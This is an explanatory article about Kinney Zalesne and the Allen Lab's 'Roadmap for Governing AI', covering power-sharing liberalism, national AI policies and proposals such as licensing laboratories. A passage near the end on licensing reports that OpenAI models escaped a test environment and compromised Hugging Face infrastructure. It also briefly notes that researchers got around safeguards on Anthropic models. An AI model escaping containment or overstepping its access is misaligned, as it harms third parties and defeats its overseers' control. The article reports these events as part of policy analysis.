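# Kinney Zalesne and the Allen Lab Roadmap for Governing AI

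## Kinney Zalesne's career and the making of the roadmap

Kinney Zalesne is an American political strategist and writer who has been a prosecutor, a Justice Department official, the president of a nonprofit and an executive at Microsoft. She co-wrote "A Roadmap for Governing AI: Technology Governance and Power-Sharing Liberalism", a paper about how governments should direct artificial intelligence (AI). A Harvard research group, the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, released the roadmap as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published a revised version a year later.

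In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should begin by deciding what AI is for. Their answer is human flourishing, meaning that people live well and direct their own lives, alone and together. Most rules for AI aim to limit harm, with regulators sorting uses by risk, banning the worst and attaching conditions to others. Allen and colleagues consider this work necessary but too narrow. They argue that human flourishing requires public investment in people, research and democratic institutions as well as rules for companies.

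Zalesne came to this subject late, after some three decades in law, politics, nonprofits and business.

### From Philadelphia to Microsoft

After Yale and Harvard Law School, Zalesne returned to Philadelphia, where she clerked for a federal judge and then worked as an assistant district attorney, according to *Baldwin Celebrates Its 135th Graduating Class* (2023), a notice from her old school, The Baldwin School, about a commencement where she spoke. In 1995 she became a White House Fellow, a one-year post in a senior federal office for people from outside government. She worked on domestic policy for Vice President Al Gore and then on the 1996 Clinton-Gore re-election campaign.

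The fullest chronology of her career is iiab.live's *Kinney Zalesne*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry from the spring of 2023. By that account, she joined the Justice Department in 1997 to handle juvenile justice legislation and became counsel to Attorney General Janet Reno the next year. In WTOP News' *Get to know DC delegate candidate Kinney Zalesne*, a questionnaire from 2026, she wrote that while at the department she had helped defeat Republican attempts to end after-school programs, and that the programs had helped reduce crime in Washington. Crime was falling across the country in those years, and criminologists still disagree about why, so it is hard to say how much any one policy contributed.

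In 2000 she became president of College Summit (now PeerForward), a nonprofit that helps low-income students get to college. Jewish Insider's *Longtime Jewish activist mounts bid for D.C. congressional delegate seat* says she started the organization. But *Kinney Zalesne*, a voter guide's page on the 2026 race that draws on her campaign's material, says she left the Justice Department to help College Summit's co-founder, J.B. Schramm, expand an existing program. The guide's account is more credible, since a campaign has little reason to understate its candidate's role. The guide also credits her with increasing the budget twentyfold.

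Zalesne's biography describes her as president of a nonprofit "named 'Social Entrepreneur of the Year' at Davos". The nonprofit, College Summit, won that award in 2008, after she had left. By 2004 she had moved to Hillel, the Jewish campus organization, as its executive vice president for the United States. She then returned to campaigns, as a strategist for Hillary Clinton's 2006 Senate race and 2008 presidential bid.

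During those years she also worked with the pollster Mark Penn on *Microtrends: The Small Forces Behind Tomorrow's Big Changes*, which came out in 2007 and became a bestseller. Penn argues that broad national trends hide the groups that matter. In his view, once about one percent of the population, or roughly three million Americans in 2007, makes the same deliberate choice against the habits of the majority, the group is large enough to support a new product or tip an election. The method is to search polls and official statistics for growing groups of about this size and work out what they might want from businesses and politicians. One of the book's examples is the "extreme commuter", who spends at least ninety minutes getting to work and as long getting home. The average American commute at the time was under half an hour, so a planner who looked only at the average would miss these people.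 The method is better for finding a group than for showing that it will keep growing or that its members will act together.

The book's cover credits "Mark J. Penn with E. Kinney Zalesne", the usual wording for a collaborator who ranks below the main author. The publisher, Hachette Book Group, also puts her biography below Penn's on its author page, *Mark Penn*. The Baldwin School wrote that she "co-wrote" the book. The biography on Zalesne's own website is more careful. It says she "collaborated" with Penn and uses "co-wrote" only for the *Wall Street Journal* column they produced for a year afterwards.

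Zalesne ran a consulting firm for chief executives from 2009 and joined Microsoft in 2013. Sources give her two titles there, General Manager of Corporate Strategy and General Manager of Responsible Growth Strategy, which she held in succession. According to the Wikipedia copy, she started as a principal strategist, became a general manager in 2015, co-led the Corporate Strategy team for five years, and took the Responsible Growth title in 2020. The entry gives no reference for these dates, but they fit the Baldwin School's account that she spent almost nine years at Microsoft, most of them co-leading Corporate Strategy. That account would put her departure around 2022. Her own biography and the one printed with her first Harvard publication give only the Corporate Strategy title.

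Alongside her business career, Zalesne raised money for the Democratic Party. She became a deputy national finance chair of the Democratic National Committee, and in 2021 she founded the Women's Executive Network, which Washingtonian describes as a group of women business leaders who give to Democratic candidates and meet with female politicians. In 2024 she was a national co-chair of Women for Harris. In 2026 she ran for the District of Columbia's non-voting seat in Congress and lost the Democratic primary to Robert White, according to WTOP News' *White wins DC delegate primary, saying ‘people are tired of losing’* (2026).

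### The Harvard network

The roadmap came out of a research program that covers much more than AI. The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation is part of the Ash Center at Harvard Kennedy School, and its director is the political philosopher Danielle Allen. Its staff and fellows study how to repair democratic institutions and try to put some of the repairs into practice. They have made a tool that lets towns publish their budgets in a form residents can use, and have surveyed how Massachusetts municipalities use technology to involve the public. One of the lab's premises is that democracy should be a test for every kind of public policy rather than a separate policy area. Allen calls the underlying philosophy power-sharing liberalism, which protects people's right to share in governing as firmly as their right to be left alone.

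Zalesne was connected to the lab through one of its projects, GETTING-Plurality, short for Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance. The project aims to work out how democracies should govern new technologies and to use new technologies to govern better, for example by helping large numbers of citizens deliberate together. "Plurality" refers to the founders' view that human intelligence, and possibly artificial intelligence too, comes in many forms. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' launch notice, *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, names Allen as leader and lists among the members Allison Stanger, a professor of international politics, the economist Glen Weyl and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The network's outside partners included Microsoft Research and the Collective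 Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that Zalesne's website lists among her board positions.

Her rank in the network was informal. The preprint describes her as a "member", while her own website uses "Senior Advisor", which is also a category in the launch notice. She does not seem to have been a fellow of the lab. Its current roster lists Allen and Sarah Hubbard as staff and three more of the preprint's authors as alumni. Zalesne is the only one of the original six not on it.

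### Authors, versions and funders

Allen and Zalesne had four co-authors. Hubbard was a technologist who had managed products before she joined the lab. Stanger, of Middlebury College, co-directed the network. Shlomit Wagman held research posts at Harvard's law and public policy schools, and Woojin Lim was still an undergraduate, studying philosophy and government. The names are in alphabetical order, so Zalesne's place at the end does not reflect how much she contributed.

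They finished the preprint after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 and European negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act that December, and it covers both. The Ash Center issued it in a series of occasional papers meant to draw comment. Allen presented the work at a session of the network, where the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich served as commentator. A recording is available as the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality — A Roadmap for Governing AI*.

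The journal version, *A roadmap for governing AI* (2025), by Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, runs to 23 pages in *AI and Ethics* and has a seventh author, Omoaholo Omoakhalen, listed after Zalesne. In the preprint's abstract, power-sharing liberalism is the third of four steps, after the definitions and a review of what governments are already doing. The journal abstract presents it first, as the framework for everything else, and mentions 17 recommendations that follow from it, so the 2025 text is the version to cite for that number.

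The funding came through the network. The authors thank the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder; the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation; the accounting and consulting firm EY; Microsoft; and the Ash Center itself in the preprint. Microsoft's support deserves more attention than the authors give it, because the company is one of the largest investors in AI and would have to follow any rules the roadmap inspired. Its research arm was also a partner of the network, and one of the six authors had worked at Microsoft for almost nine years. The preprint's entry under "competing interests" is only "Not applicable".

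There is no sign that Microsoft influenced the text, much of which is unfriendly to companies like it. The roadmap argues that governments have left too much of the governance of technology to profit-maximizing firms, and that those firms should answer to everyone they affect, not only to shareholders. Still, readers weighing what the roadmap asks of AI companies, and what it leaves out, should know who helped pay for it. The authors disclosed the funding, but they could easily have added a sentence on why they saw no conflict in it.

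### What can be credited to Zalesne

The roadmap's preprint states that its six authors, including Zalesne, "contributed evenly", so no particular proposal can be credited to her alone. Her website refers to "her innovative proposals regarding AI governance", but any of these that come from the roadmap belong equally to her co-authors.

Some of the wording is easier to trace because it comes from *Putting Flourishing First* (Zalesne and Pyati, 2023), a three-page brief from April 2023, nine months before the preprint. In it, Zalesne and Pyati argue that technology companies should have to show that their products are good for people. Nick Pyati is a technology strategist who, like Zalesne, once worked at the Justice Department. Allen and her co-authors list the brief among the works that they "adapt" or republish with permission.

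In the best-known passage, Zalesne and Pyati imagine product designers at whiteboards in corporate offices and startup garages, asking how customers will use a technology, whether it beats the competition and how much money it can make. They write that hardly anyone asks, "does our technology advance human flourishing?" The scene reappears in the preprint with nearly the same opening and the same closing question, but the preprint adds a question about how to keep customers inside a company's "ecosystem", the set of linked products that makes it inconvenient to leave.

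Zalesne and Pyati do not present the scene as a memory of Microsoft, and they offer no survey, interview or internal document to show that designers rarely ask the question. The preprint adds no evidence, and the only source it cites for the passage is the brief. The claim may well be true, and Zalesne, who helped run corporate strategy at Microsoft, was in a position to know.

Two other paragraphs appear almost unchanged in the roadmap. According to one, a society must declare the purpose of its technology before it can steer it, and people should say "out loud that we prefer to flourish". The other compares convenient but opaque products to the bargain that autocrats offer their citizens, "prosperity at the price of freedom". These are among the plainest and most quotable lines in the paper, much of which is about definitions and agency structures. It is not known how Zalesne and Pyati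 divided the writing. Pyati is not an author of the roadmap, though the acknowledgements thank him for his comments.

The ideas behind the lines are older than the brief. Zalesne and Pyati wrote it as a commentary on a white paper by Allen and five colleagues about decentralized social technologies, meaning online networks that no single company controls. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *New GETTING-Plurality Research Network Brief* calls that white paper the network's foundational text, and Zalesne and Pyati acknowledge their debt to it. They restated its reasoning, which runs from technology's purpose through personal autonomy to democratic values, for people who would never read the original. Three of the roadmap's four basic propositions closely follow the brief's first three headings. The fourth, on the economic conditions for autonomy, has no counterpart there and draws on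 other work by Allen.

So the philosophy is mainly Allen's, and Zalesne's identifiable contribution, shared with Pyati, is the language that explains it to general readers. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin used some of that language when it summarized the roadmap for its clients. Its *What does safe responsible AI really mean* illustrated the first proposition with the line that society cannot steer technology "if we don't first declare its purpose". The firm attributed the words to "the Kennedy School paper", though Zalesne and Pyati had published them the year before.

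## Power-sharing liberalism and the case against other approaches to AI

Power-sharing liberalism is Allen's attempt to correct what she regards as an old mistake in liberal thought. Liberals hold that governments exist to protect people's rights, but Allen argues that liberals have guarded negative liberties, such as privacy and free expression, much more carefully than positive liberties, such as voting and standing for office.

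### Why the right to take part counts

Allen (2023), in *Justice by Means of Democracy*, traces the mistake to the early nineteenth-century French thinker Benjamin Constant, who separated the right to own property and be left alone from the right to share in politics, and advised modern people to concentrate on the former. John Rawls, the most influential liberal philosopher of the late twentieth century, believed he had reunited the two, but Allen thinks he failed. Rawls accepted that harsh historical conditions might justify less political liberty, but never the loss of freedom of conscience, and he once called the freedoms that should come first the "more central ones".

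Allen's own argument starts from the fact that everyone lives under laws, customs and workplace rules that other people made. People can therefore control only part of their lives through private choice, and can control the rest only by helping to make the rules. Rawls hoped that a just constitution would keep the state from favoring one way of life over another, so that most citizens could safely leave politics to others. Allen replies that no state can be neutral in this way, because governments have to decide about vaccine mandates, abortion and religious dress. Their decisions look neutral mainly to people who share the culture of those in power.

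Allen calls both kinds of liberty "non-sacrificeable", but she accepts that they can conflict. She asks governments to look first for a policy that protects both, and to weigh one against the other only if that search fails. This rules out deciding in advance, as Rawls did, that political rights will give way.

Freedom itself also produces inequality. People tend to form groups by choosing spouses, friends and business partners who resemble them. These groups share jobs and contacts among their members, and in time one group may control another. Allen's answer is "difference without domination," the principle that a society should let people differ but change any rules that turn their differences into power over others.

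She takes her idea of domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and it includes power that its holder has not used. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband lets her do much as she likes, but she is free only as long as he allows it. This view permits legitimate hierarchies. It rules out segregation in the American South, which its defenders justified by appealing to freedom of association, because segregation shut Black citizens out of political power.

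Rawls's test for an inequality was whether it benefits the worst-off. A free AI service could pass that test by making poor users better off and still fail Allen's if its owners controlled what those users could read.

### From five values to tests for technology

Allen and her co-authors list five values in the roadmap, the first of which is difference without domination. The second, individual and community self-determination, means that people and communities run their own affairs. Egalitarian pluralism means that people of different backgrounds and beliefs take part as equals. "Connective and coordinating capacity" is the ability to form ties across groups and act together. The last value is collective ownership of the assets needed for shared governance. In her book, Allen uses a similar idea to argue against private prisons and armies of contractors.

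The list comes from Allen, Frankel and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies*, the white paper behind Zalesne and Pyati's brief. As Zalesne and Pyati describe it, the white paper translates each democratic value into a principle for designing technology, so self-determination becomes user control and egalitarian pluralism becomes decentralization. A reviewer of a social network might ask whether users can change what it shows them, or whether one company runs the whole system. Zalesne and Pyati call this set of translations an "adapter kit". They say it will "surely not" work precisely and predictably, but they expect each new case to improve it.

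Another problem, besides imprecision, is that the same feature can both help and harm. Zalesne and Pyati acknowledge that decentralization can free users from large platforms but also scatter them, which makes them easier to exploit. Allen (2022) had already written in *Introducing Power-sharing Liberalism* that the important question is always "what kind of decentralization". AI models that anyone can download, for example, do well on decentralization because no single company controls their use, yet the *Roadmap for Governing AI* calls for an international agreement against releasing them without regulation. That may be the right policy, but it doesn't follow from the decentralization test.

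Other work on domination is more specific. Maas's doctoral thesis, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, examines AI in fields such as healthcare and finds three ways in which developers come to dominate the people who depend on their systems: developers make most of the decisions, the systems have technical limitations, and the surrounding society already favors developers over users. A regulator could investigate each of these in a particular hospital, which is harder with "egalitarian pluralism".

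### The four propositions

In the roadmap, Allen and colleagues reduce the philosophy to four propositions:

1. Technology should advance human flourishing.
2. Flourishing requires individual autonomy.
3. Autonomy requires the values of democratic governance.
4. Autonomy requires a material base.

The last of these replaced the brief's claim that democratic values can be used to assess new technologies. The change added an account of work and wealth but removed the step that led from general values to a judgment about a particular product. In the roadmap, public agencies have to make that judgment.

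Few people would deny that technology should advance flourishing. Allen and colleagues add cases in which the pursuit of profit did the opposite. Chemical companies polluted water until regulators made them bear the cost, and algorithms designed to hold attention damaged young people's mental health. These cases show that markets can fail people, but not that every technology needs a declared public purpose. Allen and colleagues accept consumer demand as reason enough to sell products that carry minimal risk, so in practice the proposition applies mainly to riskier technology.

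Flourishing plausibly requires autonomy, but how much is less clear. Allen holds that good lives take many forms, but that people need to chart their own course in all of them. A nun who has vowed obedience looks like a counterexample. Allen could fairly answer that the nun chose the vow, but that answer implies that people need control over the large decisions in their lives and can do without it in many small ones. Someone who objects to a convenient but opaque product would then have to show that it affects the large decisions.

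The step from autonomy to democracy is the most open to dispute. One voter among millions rarely changes a law, so it is odd to say that voting gives people control over their lives. Allen replies that sharing in decisions as an equal is part of autonomy, whatever the result. In *Justice by Means of Democracy*, an admiring review that shares the book's title, Davenport (2024) raises the related problem that many citizens would rather hand most of their share of power to someone else. He asks whether that is acceptable as long as it does not allow whole groups to be dominated. Allen's theory needs an answer, since people who dislike politics may flourish without it.

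Her case is stronger on what people lose when they have no say. Interviewed for Democracy Works' *The Declaration of Independence and democracy renovation* (2026), Allen said that the US federal government used to depend on the states for data and help with enforcement, which gave the states bargaining power. In her view, data systems built by the company Palantir have removed much of that dependence. She probably overstates the change, since federal agencies still have to ask states for many records. But if she is even partly right, voters have lost influence through their state governments without losing the right to vote, and that loss would not violate rules that protect only individual rights.

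The economic proposition is about work as much as income. Allen and colleagues want technology that extends what people can do in the economy instead of replacing them. In remarks summarized by the Ash Center, Allen criticized a future in which technology companies keep control and the state supports displaced workers with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. She feared that this could produce a divided society dependent on welfare. The argument assumes that enough useful work will remain. If AI can eventually do most jobs more cheaply, income or a share in ownership may be the only material support left, and Allen and colleagues say little about that case.

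### How five governments approached AI

Allen and colleagues compared this framework with the policies of five governments at the start of 2024. They found that each had mostly extended its existing political traditions to AI.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require it to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that subverts state power. The final rules were easier on companies than an earlier draft, which would have made them responsible for whatever their systems produced. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

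The EU's AI Act follows the risk-based method: it bans social scoring by governments, for example, and sets legal requirements for software that ranks job applicants. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

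Japan had no binding AI law when the preprint appeared, but its government had published principles that presented AI as a means to human dignity, inclusion and sustainability. The law it passed in 2025 still relies on cooperation and carries no fines. The United Kingdom left AI to existing regulators in areas such as workplace safety, equality and competition, and still had no general AI law at the end of 2025.

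The American approach, set out in a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked, added attention to marginalized groups and gave high priority to national security and economic competition.

The Roadmap for Governing AI is not quite consistent about China. It quotes China's rules as protecting the "legitimate rights and interests of citizens", then concludes that China gives no attention to protecting rights. This may mean that Chinese citizens cannot enforce such promises against the state, which would be a reasonable point, but the paper does not make it.

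Their main criticism is of the democracies. They argue that privacy, accountability and transparency protect individuals but give "little guidance for how society should steer". One of their examples, an AI system that helps judges decide on bail, illustrates this. If biased data lead to biased decisions, they call this a capabilities risk, and laws against discrimination can deal with it. But judges may also rely on the system so heavily that the public stops trusting the courts. This is an interaction risk, which could arise even if the courts treated every defendant fairly.

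A liberal might object that a state that protects rights should leave the direction of technology to citizens and companies. Zalesne and Pyati would reply that someone always chooses the direction, and that companies will if the public doesn't. This reply is persuasive where a few firms dominate, but less so where users have real alternatives. It also doesn't prove that declaring a purpose helps. Japan had declared one much like the roadmap's, and Zalesne and Pyati offer no evidence that its policy worked better than the others.

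The Allen Lab's Roadmap for Governing AI makes three more specific criticisms of the EU's AI Act. It says the Act neglects harm done while companies develop AI, including bad working conditions and damage to the climate. It also calls for bans or stricter rules for some dangerous uses, such as facial recognition linked to human rights abuses, and it finds no strategy in the Act for identifying new kinds of harm as systems become more powerful. The Roadmap considers this last gap the most serious because regulators could add the missing harms and uses to the existing framework, but a law organized around known uses has no obvious place for abilities that nobody foresaw.

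The authors acknowledge in a note that they relied on a 2021 draft for their list of covered uses because the final text was not yet public. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 partly addresses their last criticism by requiring the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, but it does less to address the criticism about working conditions.

### Present harms and extreme risks

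*A Roadmap for Governing AI* also tries to settle a dispute among people who study AI. Some researchers focus on harm that AI already does, such as biased policing software and violations of privacy. Others worry about extreme risks, up to human extinction, from systems more powerful than today's. Each side has accused the other of diverting attention from what matters.

Allen and colleagues call the supposed trade-off "an organizational problem" rather than a fundamental philosophical one. They would have existing agencies deal with present harms in their own fields, while a new agency or task force watches for emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear in new models without anyone having planned them. Governments already divide work this way when they both inspect restaurants and prepare for pandemics.

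This is a good answer to anyone who says a government can take only one of the problems seriously. But the agencies would still compete for money and staff. The authors say the government needs many more engineers and that independent testing of AI would require significant public funding. Someone has to decide how much goes to investigating discrimination and how much to testing new models.

The two problems also call for different standards of evidence. Investigators can document a biased decision after it has happened, but regulators can't wait for an extinction to happen before they act. To decide which models to hold back, a new agency would first have to settle how likely a catastrophe must be before the state may restrict a product that is useful now. The answer depends partly on philosophical questions about how much weight to give to small probabilities and to people not yet born.

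The two aims sometimes require opposite policies. Openly available models can reduce the power of a few companies, which many critics of present harms want, but they also make dangerous abilities harder to contain. Dividing the work between agencies can't settle whether to allow these models.

The Roadmap for Governing AI also takes a side in the dispute. It says that believers in extreme risk have "taken cues from science fiction" and tend to prioritize unlikely catastrophes. This judgment about probability would affect how much money its authors gave each agency. Their best defense is that elected representatives should make such choices openly, and that separate agencies would make the competing claims easier to see. This is sensible, but it leaves the legislature to resolve the philosophical disagreement.

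### Flourishing, China and Congress

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted ten citations of the roadmap's journal version in early 2026. Allen's book has attracted much more discussion, and several objections to it also apply to the roadmap.

One objection is that a liberal state should not define flourishing. Allen agrees that nobody can reliably judge what will make another person happy. She believes that some lives go better than others, but that people have to discover which by trying things for themselves and deliberating together. They should also expect to correct their answers. The government should protect each person's search and provide a fair way to make decisions that everyone must share.

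Shared decisions still bind the people who lose the vote. The Roadmap for Governing AI also settles some of those decisions in advance, since it calls for public policy to steer technology toward social connectedness, economic integration and health. Someone who prefers solitude, or who would gladly let machines do all the work, may see public money spent on another person's idea of a good life. The best reply is that leaving technology to the market favors some ways of life too, and that voters can at least reverse a public decision. This reply answers the objection that the policy isn't neutral better than the objection that it coerces people who disagree.

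Two reviewers of the book raise that worry. Davenport, who shares most of Allen's aims, thinks difference without domination will clearly require some limits on negative liberties, and perhaps mild paternalism such as compulsory saving. The legal scholar John Inazu argues in The Dispatch's *Justice by Association* that governments can usually move toward Allen's goals without weakening freedom of association. Some religious groups require members to pool their property, for example, and Inazu would have the state help pay the costs of members who want to leave. Similarly, a technology rule that helps people take their data to a competitor could give them more control without forbidding anything they enjoy.

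Allen and colleagues say that governing AI will require a shared global vocabulary, yet they tie autonomy to democracy and admit that their framework is "problematic" for undemocratic societies. They hope to build on what governments already have in common, including an interest in political stability. But in her book, Allen observes that the Chinese government restricts freedom of association partly to prevent people from organizing against it. She regards such restrictions, which that government considers a means to stability, as an attack on positive liberty.

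The most workable reply is to keep two sets of rules. Democracies could apply the full philosophy at home and agree with China on narrower matters, such as not using AI to attack civilians. Neither side would need to accept the other's view of government. The drawback is that the international rules would be based on a common interest in avoiding disaster, and so would follow the limited, harm-preventing approach the authors set out to replace.

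*Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects on more practical grounds that Allen relies on "the unlikely hope" that healthy legislatures will put her conception of justice into effect. Allen has since given critics some support, saying in her Democracy Works interview that Congress had "abandoned its role as the first branch of government". The roadmap depends less on legislatures than the book does, because it assigns so much to executive agencies, but Congress would still have to fund those agencies and give them any major new powers.

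## Proposals for regulators, AI companies and public investment

Allen and colleagues divide the work of governing AI into six tasks:

1. Block and reduce the harm that comes from making and using AI.
2. Detect emergent capabilities and keep them under human control.
3. Stop people who misuse AI.
4. Steer technology toward public goods, partly by paying for research.
5. Train and recruit people who can do this work.
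6. Strengthen democratic steering capacity, the public's ability to direct the institutions that govern technology.

The first five tasks are mostly for agencies, companies and universities, while the sixth concerns elections and civic life. The preprint has 16 recommendations tied to the tasks. In the journal version, Allen and colleagues keep the six tasks but make 17 recommendations, and in the abstract they call for "transformative" public investments instead of the "correspondingly large" ones in the preprint. The preprint gives no dollar figure for these investments.

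### The executive order behind the plan

Much of the preprint builds on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Biden also set up a White House council on AI and told the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating models.

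Allen and colleagues approved of most of this but wanted to go further, for example by turning the reporting requirement into a licensing requirement. They also thought the order overlooked risks to democratic and political stability.

Presidents can revoke executive orders, as President Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025, the month the journal version came out. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a sign that Trump wanted lighter regulation. He has also tried to stop states from regulating AI in the federal government's place. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* covers his December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws.

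### Known harms and the bail example

Allen and colleagues give the example of software that helps judges decide on bail. It poses both a capabilities risk (biased predictions) and an interaction risk (lost public trust in the courts), and their plan treats these risks differently.

Under the roadmap, a developer of software for courts would evaluate it during training, before a court adopted it and while the court was using it. Independent auditors would check the evaluations against standards for high-risk uses. Existing agencies would enforce the laws against discrimination, and defendants could sue. Allen and colleagues want every agency to have an office with AI expertise, like the innovation lab at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

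To address the interaction risk, regulators would ask experts on the courts whether to restrict the software or change something else. A state might limit how much weight judges can give a score. A coordinating AI regulator would share the lesson with other agencies, such as one whose staff relied too heavily on software to award benefits.

The plan deals better with bias than with lost legitimacy. Auditors can compare error rates, but there is no agreed measure of how far a risk score has weakened trust in a court. State courts also make most bail decisions, and federal regulators have little authority over them.

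Even bias is hard to audit, because fairness can be defined in more than one way. The preprint cites a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica into risk scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that an imperfect tool generally can't be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, which is as much a political choice as a technical one. Allen and colleagues don't apply their five democratic values to this case, though the values might help with that choice.

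The United States has no coordinating regulator of the kind the Roadmap describes. Some of Biden's rules for the federal government's own use of AI survived. In April 2025 Trump's budget office told federal agencies to keep their chief AI officers and to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people. Those instructions don't apply to state courts or private companies.

### Licensing laboratories

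Allen and colleagues would have the AI regulator license laboratories whose research it expects to produce new capabilities, because rules for particular uses won't cover a capability that nobody foresaw. To keep its license, a laboratory would have to meet standards for security and for evaluating models throughout their development and use. The regulator would also set conditions for releasing a model with new capabilities. Several departments, including Energy and Homeland Security, would test models themselves, partly through red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

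The preprint is unclear about who the regulator would be, calling for a "free-standing" body in one passage and giving the job to the Commerce Department in another. It is also hard to say who would need a license, because nobody can list in advance the laboratories that will produce unforeseen abilities. Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in. Regulators can measure computing power fairly easily, but if they relied on it they would miss a small model that did something new.

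Current federal policy comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump had shelved a nearly identical draft in May. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

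Trump officially rejected the roadmap's proposal, but in practice the government seems to have gained some of a licensing agency's power without its public rules. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials finalized the details of the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that they had not published them. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, had already asked whether the scheme was truly voluntary. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was still asking which models it covered.

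One reason for a company to volunteer for testing is that the government can restrict its business in other ways. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reported that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. An export license is different from permission to release a model in the US, but a company that needs one will probably hesitate to refuse a test.

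This may be worse for a philosophy of shared power than either open licensing or no licensing, since voters can't steer a process whose rules they can't read. It is also unclear who controls the testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, an independent division, were reporting informally to a White House office. The roadmap gives Commerce a central role but has no plan for protecting its experts from political pressure.

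Stronger rules now have some support. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a national framework modeled on state safety laws, with a stronger testing center at the Commerce Department. In a markup of the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the center would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The roadmap's release conditions would close that gap, provided the regulator had enough staff to apply them.

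Congress is also considering the American AI Security Act, a September 2026 bill that would impose mandatory requirements. After the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told companies to expect more congressional oversight, which is much weaker than a licensing law.

An accident in July 2026 supports the roadmap's idea of licensing laboratories as well as setting conditions for release. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during an internal evaluation, so a check just before release would have come too late, but security standards for the laboratory might have prevented it.

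### Would licensing protect the largest firms?

A large laboratory can pay for auditors and lawyers more easily than a new one, and it has more influence over what the standards require. OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A company can have both selfish and sincere reasons for wanting rules, so OpenAI's support doesn't make licensing a bad idea. But the roadmap aims to spread power, so it needs to explain why its proposed license wouldn't concentrate power in large laboratories.

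Others share the concern. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* rules out any new regulatory system that people could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. *Society-oriented AI governance*, a 2026 paper, warns that a central regulator may be slow and come to serve the industry it regulates. It proposes making government an equal partner with companies and other groups, but this could give the largest companies even more influence.

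Allen and colleagues would license only laboratories working on new capabilities, not makers of simpler tools. They also call for anti-monopoly tools, citing the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania. One would require a company that sells computing power to AI developers to serve its rivals on equal terms. Another would bar it from owning a developer that competes with its customers.

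These measures could offset some of the advantage that licensing gives to large firms, but the preprint covers them in one sentence and doesn't connect them to licensing. Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020, and a judge didn't order remedies until 2025. Writing fair-dealing conditions into the license itself would be quicker.

### Public computing power

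Testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power, most of which belongs to a few companies. A regulator that rents computing power from them depends on firms it may have to restrain. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend that the Energy Department invest in public computing power "independent from the private sector". The department is a sensible choice because it already oversees the national laboratories and works closely with the security agencies.

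If the government also let universities and small companies use these machines, they could do research that only large firms can now afford. This might help competition more than a lighter licensing process would, because a licensed startup still can't train a large model without the computers to do it.

The government has expanded public computing since 2024, with much corporate help. The National Science Foundation began piloting a shared AI research resource in January 2024 with contributions from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two supercomputers with the chipmaker AMD. The companies involved help pay for the machines and share the computing time. The next month Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. Such arrangements help researchers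 but don't give regulators the independence that the roadmap asks for.

### Certification for low-risk tools

Most AI tools would not need a license. Allen and colleagues suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, help set up a certification board with industry support for these tools. Developers would declare their own tools low-risk and seek a certificate that might help them win customers. The AI regulator would routinely audit the board's catalog.

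They give "the Vitamin Board" as the model but don't explain which body they mean. Dietary supplements are not an encouraging precedent, because American manufacturers can pay private organizations to verify their products, but many sell them without this check. A voluntary AI certificate would likewise miss the developers with the most to hide. Auditors would need to look for mistakes in the catalog and for risky tools left out of it.

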